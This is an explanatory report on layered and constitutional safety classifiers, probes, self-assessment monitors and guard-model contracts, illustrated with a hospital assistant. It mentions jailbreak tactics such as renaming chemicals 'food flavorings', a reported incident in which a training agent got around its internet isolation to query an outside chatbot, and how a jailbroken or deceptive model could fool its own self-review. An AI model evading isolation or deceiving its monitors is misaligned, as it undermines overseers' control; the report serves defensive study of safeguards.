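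People who write rules also disagree about where the limits are. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases where their models disagreed with the labels in public tests. Using their own constitution, they judged the label wrong in 51.5% of the cases, including 77% of the apparent misses. For example, one test had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. With the corrected labels, the smaller model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

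Many of the corrections seem reasonable, but the review covered only disagreements, so it would have missed cases where the model and the label were both wrong. A company with stricter rules about jokes would also count more misses. The hospital therefore can't learn much from a miss rate unless it knows which rules the testers applied.

A classifier may also miss harms that its constitution doesn't list. HaloGuard's constitution covers harmful requests but not abusive language as such, so an insult that asks for nothing harmful scores close to zero. A developer can add a category for each new harm, but only after someone notices it.

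Truth is harder to put into rules because it depends on evidence outside the conversation. The false ibuprofen draft breaks none of the rules described so far. The hospital could forbid "false statements about medicines", but the classifier would learn how false statements tend to sound, plus any facts it memorised. A constitutional classifier has only the conversation and its training, which may be out of date, whereas a fact checker can look up the drug label.

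A constitution can forbid insults, but the effect of tone also depends on the reader. For example, "Don't worry" may comfort one patient and lead another to ignore a warning. Detailed style rules may not suit the answering model either. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI dropped most of them from its Model Spec in October 2026.

The hospital can sometimes turn a known fact into a rule about wording. For example, it could forbid "telling someone who takes lisinopril that ibuprofen is fine, without advising them to ask a pharmacist or doctor". This rule is specific enough to generate examples from, and an exchange classifier could catch the draft if the patient had mentioned lisinopril in the request. But the hospital would need a similar rule for every pair of medicines that interact, so looking up interactions would be simpler.

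## Layered classifiers, and how they compare with constitutional ones

A constitution specifies what a classifier should block, but not how much computation to spend on each conversation. Almost all conversations are harmless, so a large classifier that reads every one spends most of its computation on harmless text. Developers reduce this computation by arranging classifiers in layers, most commonly in a cascade, where a checker that uses little computation examines everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more.

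### What a cascade costs

Let c₁ be the cost of running the first stage on one exchange (a request and its answer), c₂ the cost of the second stage, and f the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. Then

average cost per exchange = c₁ + f × c₂

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) uses this formula and counts only harmless exchanges in f, because harmful ones are too rare in real traffic to affect the total.

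*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the exchange classifier, describes a cascade of two such classifiers. The first costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the average is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The cascade therefore uses 43% as much compute as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, because it runs on every exchange. If the hospital's assistant handled 100,000 exchanges a day, the first stage would run on all of them and the second on 10,000. Passing on half as many exchanges would save about 12% of the total compute, while halving the compute used by the first stage would save about 38%.

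Anthropic's cascade used 5.4 times less compute than its single exchange classifier, but most of that saving came from a newer model and a more efficient program, which had already cut the second stage's compute by a factor of three. The cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the rounded figures above would give.

A cascade also reduces false alarms, because it blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. A flag from the first stage only sends the exchange to the second, so developers can set the first stage's threshold low without refusing many harmless requests. However, a bad exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage flags 98 of 100 bad exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches about 88.

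In tests by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its second stage alone. They think the weaker first stage screened out more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct flags. They warn that the improvement may not hold against attackers, who only have to fool the weaker model, because the stronger model never receives requests that the weaker one rates as harmless.

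### Probes

Since the first stage uses most of the compute, Anthropic looked for one that needs less. A probe is a small classifier that takes the internal activations of the guarded model as input. The model already computes these activations as it processes and generates text, so the probe adds very little computation.

At each token t, the probe computes a score z and turns it into a probability of harm p:

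zₜ = W · aₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ)

Here aₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers at that token, W holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. σ converts any number into a probability. The score z is called a logit. Training adjusts only W and b, not the guarded model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* illustrates the saving in computation with Google's open model Gemma 3. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

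Anthropic smooths the scores because one odd word can produce a high score and stop a harmless answer. During training, each score is the average of the logits for the latest 16 tokens, so the probe has to detect signs of harm over a stretch of text. In live use, a running average smooths the scores and needs only one stored number.

Another difficulty is that each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give forbidden instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph, since half the examples that start this way are labelled harmful. Anthropic's loss instead gives most weight to the tokens where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm, and almost none to those it rates as harmless. The probe can then rate the opening paragraph as harmless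 without a penalty, but assigning a high probability of harm to any part of a harmless answer brings a large one. Smoothing and weighting together stopped more attacks than either did alone. They also worked better for the probe than the running-maximum method from Anthropic's 2025 system.

Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. With every classifier's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe did better than the cascade's first stage and almost as well as the second. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. However, it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The test also used old attacks, none of which were designed to defeat the probe.

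As with steering, a hospital that rents its model online can't normally use a probe. It would need a small text classifier as its first stage, which would cost more to run.

### Anthropic's production system

The system Anthropic described in January 2026 uses the probe as the first stage of a cascade. The probe scores every exchange while the answer is being written. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, also checks the exchange. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. Because the first stage uses almost no compute, the formula puts the cascade's total compute at little more than 5.5% of what running the second stage on every exchange would use.

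In a simple cascade, the second stage alone decides the escalated cases. Anthropic instead combines both logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the probe returns a logit of 2, which is a probability of 88%, and the classifier returns −3, or about 5%. The final score is −0.25, or about 44%. That is below a threshold of 50%, so the answer would continue. A higher logit from the probe could still outweigh the classifier's. Combining the probe and classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

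The table adds the two cascades to the earlier comparison of Anthropic's designs. It shows computing use relative to the oldest design, and a serious failure still means detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Computing | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
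| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the newest design uses far less compute than the oldest. If the oldest added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as Anthropic's published 2025 system did, the newest would add less than 1%.

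The cascade with the probe did slightly worse on refusals, refusing 50 requests in 100,000, compared with 36 for the cascade without it. The probe's extra flags on scientific questions may be part of the reason. But the two rates come from deployments that guarded different models and may have received different requests.

The ranking on failures is much less certain, because a single failure in 198,000 attempts is very little evidence. If the two cascades were equally strong and their six failures fell at random among the attempts, the one with the probe would have at most one failure about half the time. By the same calculation, it would have at most one failure about 15% of the time even if it were no stronger than the oldest design.

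Anthropic also changed the test for the two cascades, raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions, and giving participants sample questions with the scoring criteria. These later systems may therefore have faced better-prepared attackers, which would make their improvement look smaller than it was.

No participant in the reward programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against either cascade. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without the probe, using automated tools and a good deal of effort. A reward programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

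### Filtering by topic, and checking afterwards

OpenAI's 2025 design for guarding against biological weapons also has two stages. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a fast topic classifier first decides whether the text is about biology. If it is, a slower model called a reasoning monitor works through the rules before giving a verdict. The topic check is a simpler task than Anthropic's first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts.

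A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, so the first stage can be small. An attacker has to disguise the topic as well as the intention, but people attacking Anthropic's older system did this by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings".

The compute saved depends on how often the topic comes up. Biology may be a small part of a general assistant's traffic, but at the hospital, a filter that passed on everything about medicines might escalate 80% of exchanges. Even if the filter used only 2% as much compute as the monitor, the total would be 0.02 + 0.80, or 82% of the compute needed to run the monitor on everything. The hospital would do better with a first stage that separates requests for illicit painkillers from ordinary questions like the one about ibuprofen.

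By November 2026, OpenAI used classifiers alongside other protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes four kinds: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, explains how the balance changes before a model's release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. When staff begin using a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI adds the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

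After release, OpenAI also investigates past conversations, using AI agents and people. These investigators can link conversations from someone who spreads a harmful project over several accounts, which a classifier that judges one exchange at a time can't do.

An incident at OpenAI shows both the value and the limits of a later layer. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training got around its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent blocks.

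A cascade can also search stored records, though its second stage can only find problems in the records it receives. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It passed 9.2 million, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it didn't include the relevant transcripts.

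Layers can also run side by side. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several classifiers that do this, each looking for one type of harm. If a classifier flags a possible request for spam or malware, the system can steer Claude's answer with added instructions instead of blocking it.

### A model that reviews its own conversation

In October 2026, Anthropic described a layer that needs no separate classifier (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). After each answer, the system adds a short hidden instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether it refused, whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and gives a one-sentence reason.

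This takes little extra computing because the model has just processed the conversation and still holds the results in memory. A separate guard model would have to process the conversation again. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the extra computing at under 2%. Anthropic first trained Claude for the task on example assessments from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then used reinforcement learning.

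On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't reflect harmful conversations that both missed.

A false alarm rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking answers, since it is 20 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's production cascade. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, then out of 100,000 conversations self-assessment would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 999, so about one flag in 14 would be right. This many false alarms is tolerable when the flags only help decide what people investigate. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends its safety team the accounts with several serious ones.

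The method performs poorly as a live block. In Anthropic's tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which wording triggered a block and try something else. Attackers don't get this feedback when the review happens out of their sight.

The main objection is that the reviewer isn't independent. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a jailbreak may persuade the model to cooperate, and the same model then has to judge the exchange with the jailbreak still in its context. A small external classifier understands less, but the attacker hasn't already persuaded it. A model that deliberately deceives users could also lie in its assessment.

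Anthropic's results partly address this objection. Since June, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so it adds something to the existing layers. In one case, 凤凰网 reports, a single customer had more than 100,000 serious violations related to child abuse. But these successes don't measure how often a jailbreak fools the model both when it answers and when it reviews. O'Shei suggests combining self-assessment with fixed controls that a model's arguments can't change, which seems sensible.

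The probe has a milder form of the same weakness. It has its own weights, but it reads the activations of the model under attack, so a prompt that changes how the model represents a request may also change the probe's score.

Self-assessment wouldn't help much with the ibuprofen draft, because the request is harmless and the model would probably repeat its own factual mistake.

### Rules and arrangement

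Constitutional classifiers and layered classifiers solve different problems, though developers sometimes present them as alternatives. A constitution is a source of rules, while layering is a way to arrange classifiers, whatever their rules. Anthropic uses both in its production system, training a probe and an external classifier on examples generated from a constitution and then arranging them in a cascade.

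The table compares one constitutional classifier that checks every exchange with a layered design that may or may not use a constitution.

| | Single constitutional classifier | Layered classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | A written constitution, through synthetic examples | Any source, and each layer can have a different one |
| What it reads | The request, the answer or both, every time | The first layer reads everything; later layers read only what it passes on |
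| Cost | The full cost of the classifier on every exchange | In a cascade, c₁ + f × c₂ |
| Changing a rule | Edit the constitution, generate examples and retrain | May need changes to only one layer, but the layers before it must still pass on the relevant cases |
| Typical failure | A harm that the constitution omits, or a shortcut learned from the examples | An early layer clears a case that a later one would have caught |

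For a small service, one constitutional classifier may well be the better choice. It has only one threshold to set, and when it makes a mistake, the developers know where to look. A cascade becomes worthwhile when traffic is heavy enough that the computing it saves justifies the extra work of testing the stages together.

Both designs fail if they aren't running. *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that faults in the surrounding software can defeat the safeguards as well as a jailbreak can. Switching a classifier off has the same effect, as in the case The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A miss rate measured in testing doesn't account for conversations that bypass the classifier.

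Both designs still require developers to choose a threshold. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" once set off the filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had made unusually strict because the underlying model was so good at hacking. The same question later received a normal answer.

### One broad guard or several specialists

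Layered designs often divide the work by subject, on the theory that a model learns each kind of harm less well when it has to learn many. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this theory in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They built GuardZoo, a set of 32,460 conversations from nine earlier collections, and relabelled them under 15 categories of harm. Three language models gave matching labels to 20,133 conversations, and people decided the labels for the rest.

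RouteGuard has a router and five specialist checkers, which cover agents' actions, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The router reads the conversation and sends it to one or more specialists, or to none if it looks harmless. RouteGuard then reports every violation that any of the chosen specialists finds. This matters because about 35% of the unsafe conversations fall into more than one category.

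Mo and colleagues compared RouteGuard with single guard models trained on the same data. In the table, "familiar" conversations come from the same collections as the training data, and "new" ones come from two collections that the researchers held back. The category score is an F1 score for naming the right kinds of harm.

| Guard | Safe or unsafe, familiar | Category, familiar | Safe or unsafe, new | Category, new |
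|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 88.2% | 70.4 | 84.8% | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 89.0% | 71.8 | 81.5% | 23.1 |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 89.2% | 72.2 | 87.1% | 53.0 |

The specialists made almost no difference on familiar conversations, but RouteGuard did far better than Qwen3Guard on new ones. This comparison is the better evidence for specialisation, because Mo and colleagues built RouteGuard's router and specialists from Qwen3Guard.

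The published scores imply that in every 1,000 new conversations, RouteGuard caught about 127 unsafe ones and Llama Guard about 149. RouteGuard was still more accurate overall because it raised about 45 fewer false alarms. Llama Guard might therefore be better for a service where misses matter more than false alarms, although different thresholds could change the comparison.

RouteGuard also takes considerable compute, because its router has 8 billion parameters and reads everything, while each specialist has only 0.6 billion. It shares the main weakness of a cascade, since a harmful conversation gets through if the router sends it to no specialist.

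Developers can extend the system to cover a new kind of harm without retraining all of it. They train one new specialist, leave the others unchanged and adjust the router using a fifth of the full data. In a test that added the five subjects one after another, this method preserved performance on the older subjects better than repeatedly retraining a single model.

### Guards that read the policy as they work

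Some guard models take the rules as input along with each conversation, so they don't need retraining when the rules change. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a text, and returns a decision with its reasoning. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the approach suits new or changing harms, subjects with few training examples, and cases where an explanation matters more than speed.

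A developer can change such a policy in hours, while retraining a classifier might take weeks. But according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on large sets of examples still do better on complex tasks. Reasoning about policies also takes a lot of computing, and OpenAI had used up to 16% of its total computing on it in some launches.

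*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that guards have difficulty following a written policy. It tests them on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the guard has to name every rule that the conversation breaks. At the first level, the guard can judge each rule separately. At the second, some rules change the effect of others. For example, the hospital might require every answer about painkillers to recommend asking a pharmacist, unless the patient has already done so. It might also require these answers to mention the risk to the kidneys if the patient takes lisinopril. The third level expresses similar rules in invented terms that the policy defines, so the guard can't rely on what it learned about safety in training.

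OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, named exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. Newer models would probably do better.

These scores are lower than the accuracy a service would get if it only needed to allow or block. The policies average about 21 rules, so a guard that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only about half the time. The guard could also name the wrong rule and still be right to block. The fall from the first level to the second matters more, because real policies are full of exceptions. A hospital that uses such a guard should keep its rules as separate as it can and test every exception with examples.

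A guard that reads the policy works well as the second stage of a cascade, where its extra computation is needed for only a small share of the traffic. But its flexibility then depends on the first stage. Suppose the hospital adds a rule about ibuprofen and lisinopril to the policy, while the first stage still looks only for attempts to obtain illicit painkillers. The first stage will give the ibuprofen question a low score, so the guard with the new rule will never receive it.

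## What the checkers must tell each other

The hospital's new rule about ibuprofen and lisinopril failed because of a fault in the connection between two checkers, so testing each checker alone would not have revealed it. Software engineers guard against such faults by treating the interface between two modules as a contract that specifies what a module will receive, what it must return, and what happens if it returns nothing.

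### One message for each finding

A plain yes or no is enough to block an answer but not to repair it, because it doesn't show which sentence is wrong. A more useful message has seven fields, which the table fills in for the fact checker's finding on the second sentence of the ibuprofen draft. The score and version numbers are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Rewrite (claim contradicted) |
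| Score | 0.97, the estimated probability that the claim is false |
| Exact words | "It does not affect your blood pressure." (characters 39–77) |
| Reason | Ibuprofen can cause or worsen high blood pressure |
| Evidence | Prescription label for ibuprofen tablets, section on high blood pressure |
| Policy version | Medicines policy, version 12 |
| Text version | Draft 1 |

The finding needs the exact words of the claim because the fact checker tested a rewritten version, which names ibuprofen and lisinopril and appears nowhere in the draft. The rewriter uses the character positions to find what to change, but they are valid for only one version of the draft. If the tone checker has edited the draft since, the finding may no longer apply, and the orchestrator should run the fact checker again. The policy version helps an investigator work out why a draft passed in March and a similar one failed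 in April.

The first sentence needs its own message. The fact checker found that sentence unsupported, not contradicted, and adding advice to ask a pharmacist would repair it.

A checker also needs a way to report that it reached no verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B as a guard, set to reason at length. In about 20% of cases, the model ran out of tokens before giving a verdict. An orchestrator that treats a missing verdict as approval would have let all of those cases through.

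### Two toolkits

IBM's toolkit OneShield separates finding a problem from acting on it. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator that sends a text to several detectors at once. It waits for the slowest to finish, then gives the text and all the findings to a policy manager, which passes the text, blocks it or masks part of it. Developers can therefore apply European privacy rules in one place and Californian rules in another without changing the detectors.

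The detectors return different things. Classifiers return a label for a sentence or paragraph. Extractors return a list of pairs, each containing some words from the text and their type, such as "name" or "phone number". Comparison detectors return matching passages from a reference collection.

The detectors send all their findings to the policy manager and none to each other. The manager can therefore allow people's names and mildly abusive language when they appear separately, but block a sentence that combines a name with any sign of hate.

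This design is fast, but it doesn't suit every pair of checkers. For example, a tone checker needs the fact checker's findings to judge whether "Yes, ibuprofen is fine" sounds too certain. In OneShield, the policy manager would have to compare the tone with those findings. OneShield's fact checker also returns only a yes or no for the whole response, which wouldn't identify the sentence a rewriter needs to fix.

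NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails passes on the name of a "canonical form", a standard description of what a user might want. According to DeLuca and colleagues (2025), the toolkit turns the user's words into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, finds the nearest stored form, and follows predefined rules. If a patient asks, "Can I have Nurofen with my heart tablets?", the nearest form should be something like "ask about a drug interaction". If it is "ask for pain relief" instead, the toolkit applies the wrong rules. Passing on the distance to the nearest form, as well as its name, would help later modules spot a poor match.

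### Sentences, claims and whole answers

The four checkers in the ibuprofen example divide text differently. The fact checker works on claims, the simulated readers respond to a whole reply, and the harm classifier may score every token or the whole exchange. The orchestrator can use character positions to match their results to the same text. The result for a claim drawn from two sentences can list the positions of both, and a verdict on the whole reply can list the positions where the reply starts and ends.

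Timing is harder to reconcile, because some checkers can judge an answer as it appears and others need the finished text. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compromises by checking one sentence at a time. The model writes into a hidden buffer. At the end of each sentence, the guard judges the request and everything written so far while the model continues with the next sentence. The user sees a sentence only after it passes.

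Because the two models work in parallel, the checks add little delay. In a simulation with answers of about 16 short segments, each check took 36 milliseconds. Stopping the model for every check added 576 milliseconds, whereas checking in parallel added 36 when the model generated up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the guard fell behind and the delay rose to about 103 milliseconds.

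On average over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. The other guards' results show the risk of connecting a whole-answer checker to a stream. For StreamSafe, one of the five sets, the table shows each guard's F1 score on complete answers and how often it flagged a safe answer at any point when given the text one sentence at a time.

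| Guard | F1, complete answers | Safe answers flagged while streaming |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 98.7 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8 | 7.4% |
| WildGuard | 95.4 | 45.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, whole-answer version | 95.3 | 45.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.8 | 59.4% |

WildGuard and GPT-5.5 performed almost equally well on complete answers, but WildGuard raised about six times as many false alarms on partial ones. A streaming guard can raise a false alarm at every sentence, and a safe answer may look dangerous until its main point is clear. Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe and trained SentGuard on data from the same source, which partly explains SentGuard's lead on that set. The gap was much smaller on the other four sets, where the three guards at the bottom of the table flagged between 5% and 26% of safe answers.

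Streaming suits the harm classifier better than the fact checker. The fact checker's web search can easily take longer than the model needs to write a sentence, so the user would notice the wait. Some faults also appear only in the complete answer. Each of the three true sentences in the ibuprofen reply would pass, but no checker can tell that the warning is missing until the reply ends. The contract should therefore state whether a checker can work on partial text. For questions about medicines, the hospital would probably do better to hold back the whole answer until the checks are finished.

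### What a score of 0.8 means

A checker is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all the drafts that it scores at 0.8, about 80% should be bad. Many checkers aren't calibrated, so the same score from two of them can mean very different things. Suppose the hospital looks up past drafts that each checker scored at about 0.8, and has people judge them:

| Checker | Drafts scored about 0.8 | Bad drafts | Share bad |
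|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checker | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Harm classifier | 50 | 10 | 20% |

An orchestrator that stops any draft scoring above 0.7 would treat the two flags alike, although the harm classifier's flag is usually wrong. The hospital can fix this by repeating the count for each range of scores and replacing each score with the share measured for its range. The fact checker's 0.8 becomes 0.9, and the harm classifier's becomes 0.2.

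A checker's scores stay calibrated only on traffic like the sample used to calibrate them. If bad drafts are rarer in live use than in that sample, fewer than 80% of the drafts scored 0.8 will be bad, and a smaller share of flags will be right.

OneShield's self-harm detector shows a similar effect in practice. On a balanced test set, 96% of its flags were correct. IBM also ran it on text that volunteers had submitted to InstructLab, an open-source project for improving language models, and there only 30% to 38% of its flags were correct. The share fell because almost none of the submissions concerned self-harm. The detector's false alarm rate was lower on the submissions, at most 0.32% compared with 2% on the test set.

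Even calibrated scores may measure different things. The fact checker's 0.97 is the probability that a claim is false, while a panel's 0.36 might be the share of simulated readers who misunderstood. Neither number shows how much harm would follow. Each checker's message should state what the score estimates and which data the developers used to calibrate it.

### Overlapping and missing categories

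OneShield's health-advice detector looks for text that recommends a course of action. It would probably flag "Ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take ibuprofen", the sentence that the answer needs to pass the fact checker. Both results can be correct, because the detector reports a topic and the fact checker reports an error. But an orchestrator that receives only "flagged" and "passed" can't distinguish a topic from an error, so it needs the reason field here too.

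Even guards that use the same label apply it by different standards. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6% of the safe answers in one of Yu and colleagues' test sets as unsafe at some point during streaming, while GPT-5.5 flagged 25%.

Gaps are more dangerous than overlaps because no checker reports them. For example, a fact checker that skips imperatives won't test "take two tablets every four hours", and a harm classifier that allows common medications will pass it. The tone checker won't flag it either. The hospital can look for such gaps by listing the kinds of bad answer it worries about, assigning a checker to each, and sending an example of each through the whole system.

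### Retrieved documents and changed verdicts

Assistants often retrieve documents and add them to the request so that the model can base its answer on them. A guard that reads the combined text receives the documents too. She et al. tested whether harmless documents change a guard's verdict. They attached five matching Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests from seven public test sets. Eight language models replied to the combined requests, giving 54,179 answers.

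Five guards (three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models) judged each request and each answer twice, once with the passages and once without. The request or answer was the same both times, so the verdict should have been too.

| | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed, average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Share of changes from right to wrong | 72% | 64% |

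The last figure for answers comes from 150 changed verdicts that the researchers checked by hand. For requests, the guards' average miss rate rose by about seven points.

On 1,569 harmless requests, chosen because guards tend to flag them wrongly, the encyclopedia passages changed about 14% of verdicts. Most of these changes removed false alarms, and only a third were for the worse. Encyclopedia text apparently makes a guard more likely to label any request "safe". Adding it has much the same effect as unintentionally raising the guard's threshold for flagging.

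One passage was enough to cause most of the changes, and randomly chosen passages caused many too, so neither length nor relevance explains the effect. A guard's results on requests also poorly predicted its results on answers. The smaller gpt-oss model, for example, was the second steadiest of the five on requests but the least steady on answers.

She and her colleagues tried two remedies. More reasoning reduced the larger gpt-oss model's changed verdicts by only 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on answers. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests were for the worse. The guards date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may change their verdicts less often. A developer can check this without human labels by counting the changed verdicts.

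Withholding context can do even more damage, as it did in the *SAFESHIELD* test when the final check lost the evidence from an earlier stage. The amount of context should therefore depend on what each checker has to decide. For the hospital, a sensible starting point would be:

| Checker | Give it | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fact checker | Request, draft, drug labels, the patient's other medicines | Tone scores |
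| Tone checker | Request, draft, the fact checker's findings | The full drug labels |
| Simulated readers | Only what the patient will see | Sources and other checkers' findings |
| Harm classifier | Request and draft | Retrieved documents, unless the request is about them |

If simulated readers received the fact checker's warning, they would understand the reply better than any patient could. If the harm classifier doesn't receive documents, it can miss instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. The hospital could have a separate checker scan documents as they arrive. Whatever it decides, it should test each checker on text assembled exactly as it is in live use.

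### Checkers that belong to different organisations

A hospital may build an assistant from one company's model, another company's computers and its own checkers. Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* specifies how one such connection works. Inference hooks, which are in beta, let a company that uses Claude Enterprise attach its own checker. Before Claude starts to answer, Anthropic sends the conversation to the company's server and holds the request until the server returns "allow" or "deny", or time runs out. The server can add a reason of up to 500 characters for the user and a reference number for the company's records.

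The reply has no working field for a score, a quotation or a rewrite. The hospital could use it to stop a request that contains a patient's name, but not to correct the ibuprofen draft. The server would receive that draft only in the conversation sent with the user's next message, after the user had read it.

Each part of the conversation has a label, such as ordinary text, attachment or tool result, so the hospital's server can easily keep retrieved documents away from its harm classifier. Anthropic leaves out the system prompt and Claude's hidden reasoning, so the server can't check whether an answer followed the developer's instructions.

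Most of the risk is in the rules for what happens when a checker fails. An error or a late reply never counts as a denial. The customer decides in advance whether to block such requests or let them through unchecked. Conversations can be as large as 10 megabytes, but some common web servers reject anything over one megabyte by default. If the hospital had chosen to let failed requests through, a long document could reach Claude unchecked because the checker's server rejected it for its size.

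After repeated failures, Anthropic stops contacting the server, treats every request as a failure, and starts testing for recovery ten minutes later. In the meantime, the customer's activity feed records only that checking stopped, not which requests went unchecked. Blocking on failure is safer for sensitive data, but a fault in the hospital's server would then cut off everyone's access to the assistant.

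The contract should also state who can change a checker. According to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*, only people with permission to manage the organisation can change the hook's settings. The hospital has no such control over its suppliers' checkers. For example, Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier for child abuse images that Google runs on requests to the Claude models it hosts, separately from Anthropic's filters.

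In another design, the supplier handles detection and the customer receives the flags. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that looks for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen passwords, across many sessions and accounts. This requires stored conversations, which banks and hospitals are often reluctant to leave with a supplier. The customer can therefore keep the conversations in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, while automated systems analyse them. Flags go straight to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a comparable system in August 2026.

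The system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that each flag arrives as a "Safety Case" containing neither prompts nor responses. This protects patients' privacy if the hospital forwards its alerts to other security software, but a reviewer has to find the conversation in the hospital's storage to judge the flag. The arrangement also depends on the customer acting on the alerts. A hospital with no one to read them gains little, and a dishonest customer would receive the evidence against itself.

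With so many parties involved, each able to see and control only its own part, it can be hard to establish who is responsible for a bad result. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the invented example of an employee who tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One module adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combined messages as a mental health crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on a moment of stress.

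The paper argues that audits of single components miss such effects, while audits of the finished application may detect them without finding the cause. It offers no measurements, but in the retrieved-document experiment, the same guards missed more harmful requests when harmless passages were added.

An industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, published a framework in May 2026 that requires exactly one accountable party for each activity and rejects "shared" as an answer, according to Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*. The hospital's list might begin like this:

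| Activity | Accountable party |
|---|---|
| Keeping the drug labels current | Hospital pharmacy |
| Updating Claude's built-in classifiers | Anthropic |
| Running the misuse monitoring | Anthropic or the cloud provider, depending on the platform |
| Reviewing misuse flags | Hospital security team |
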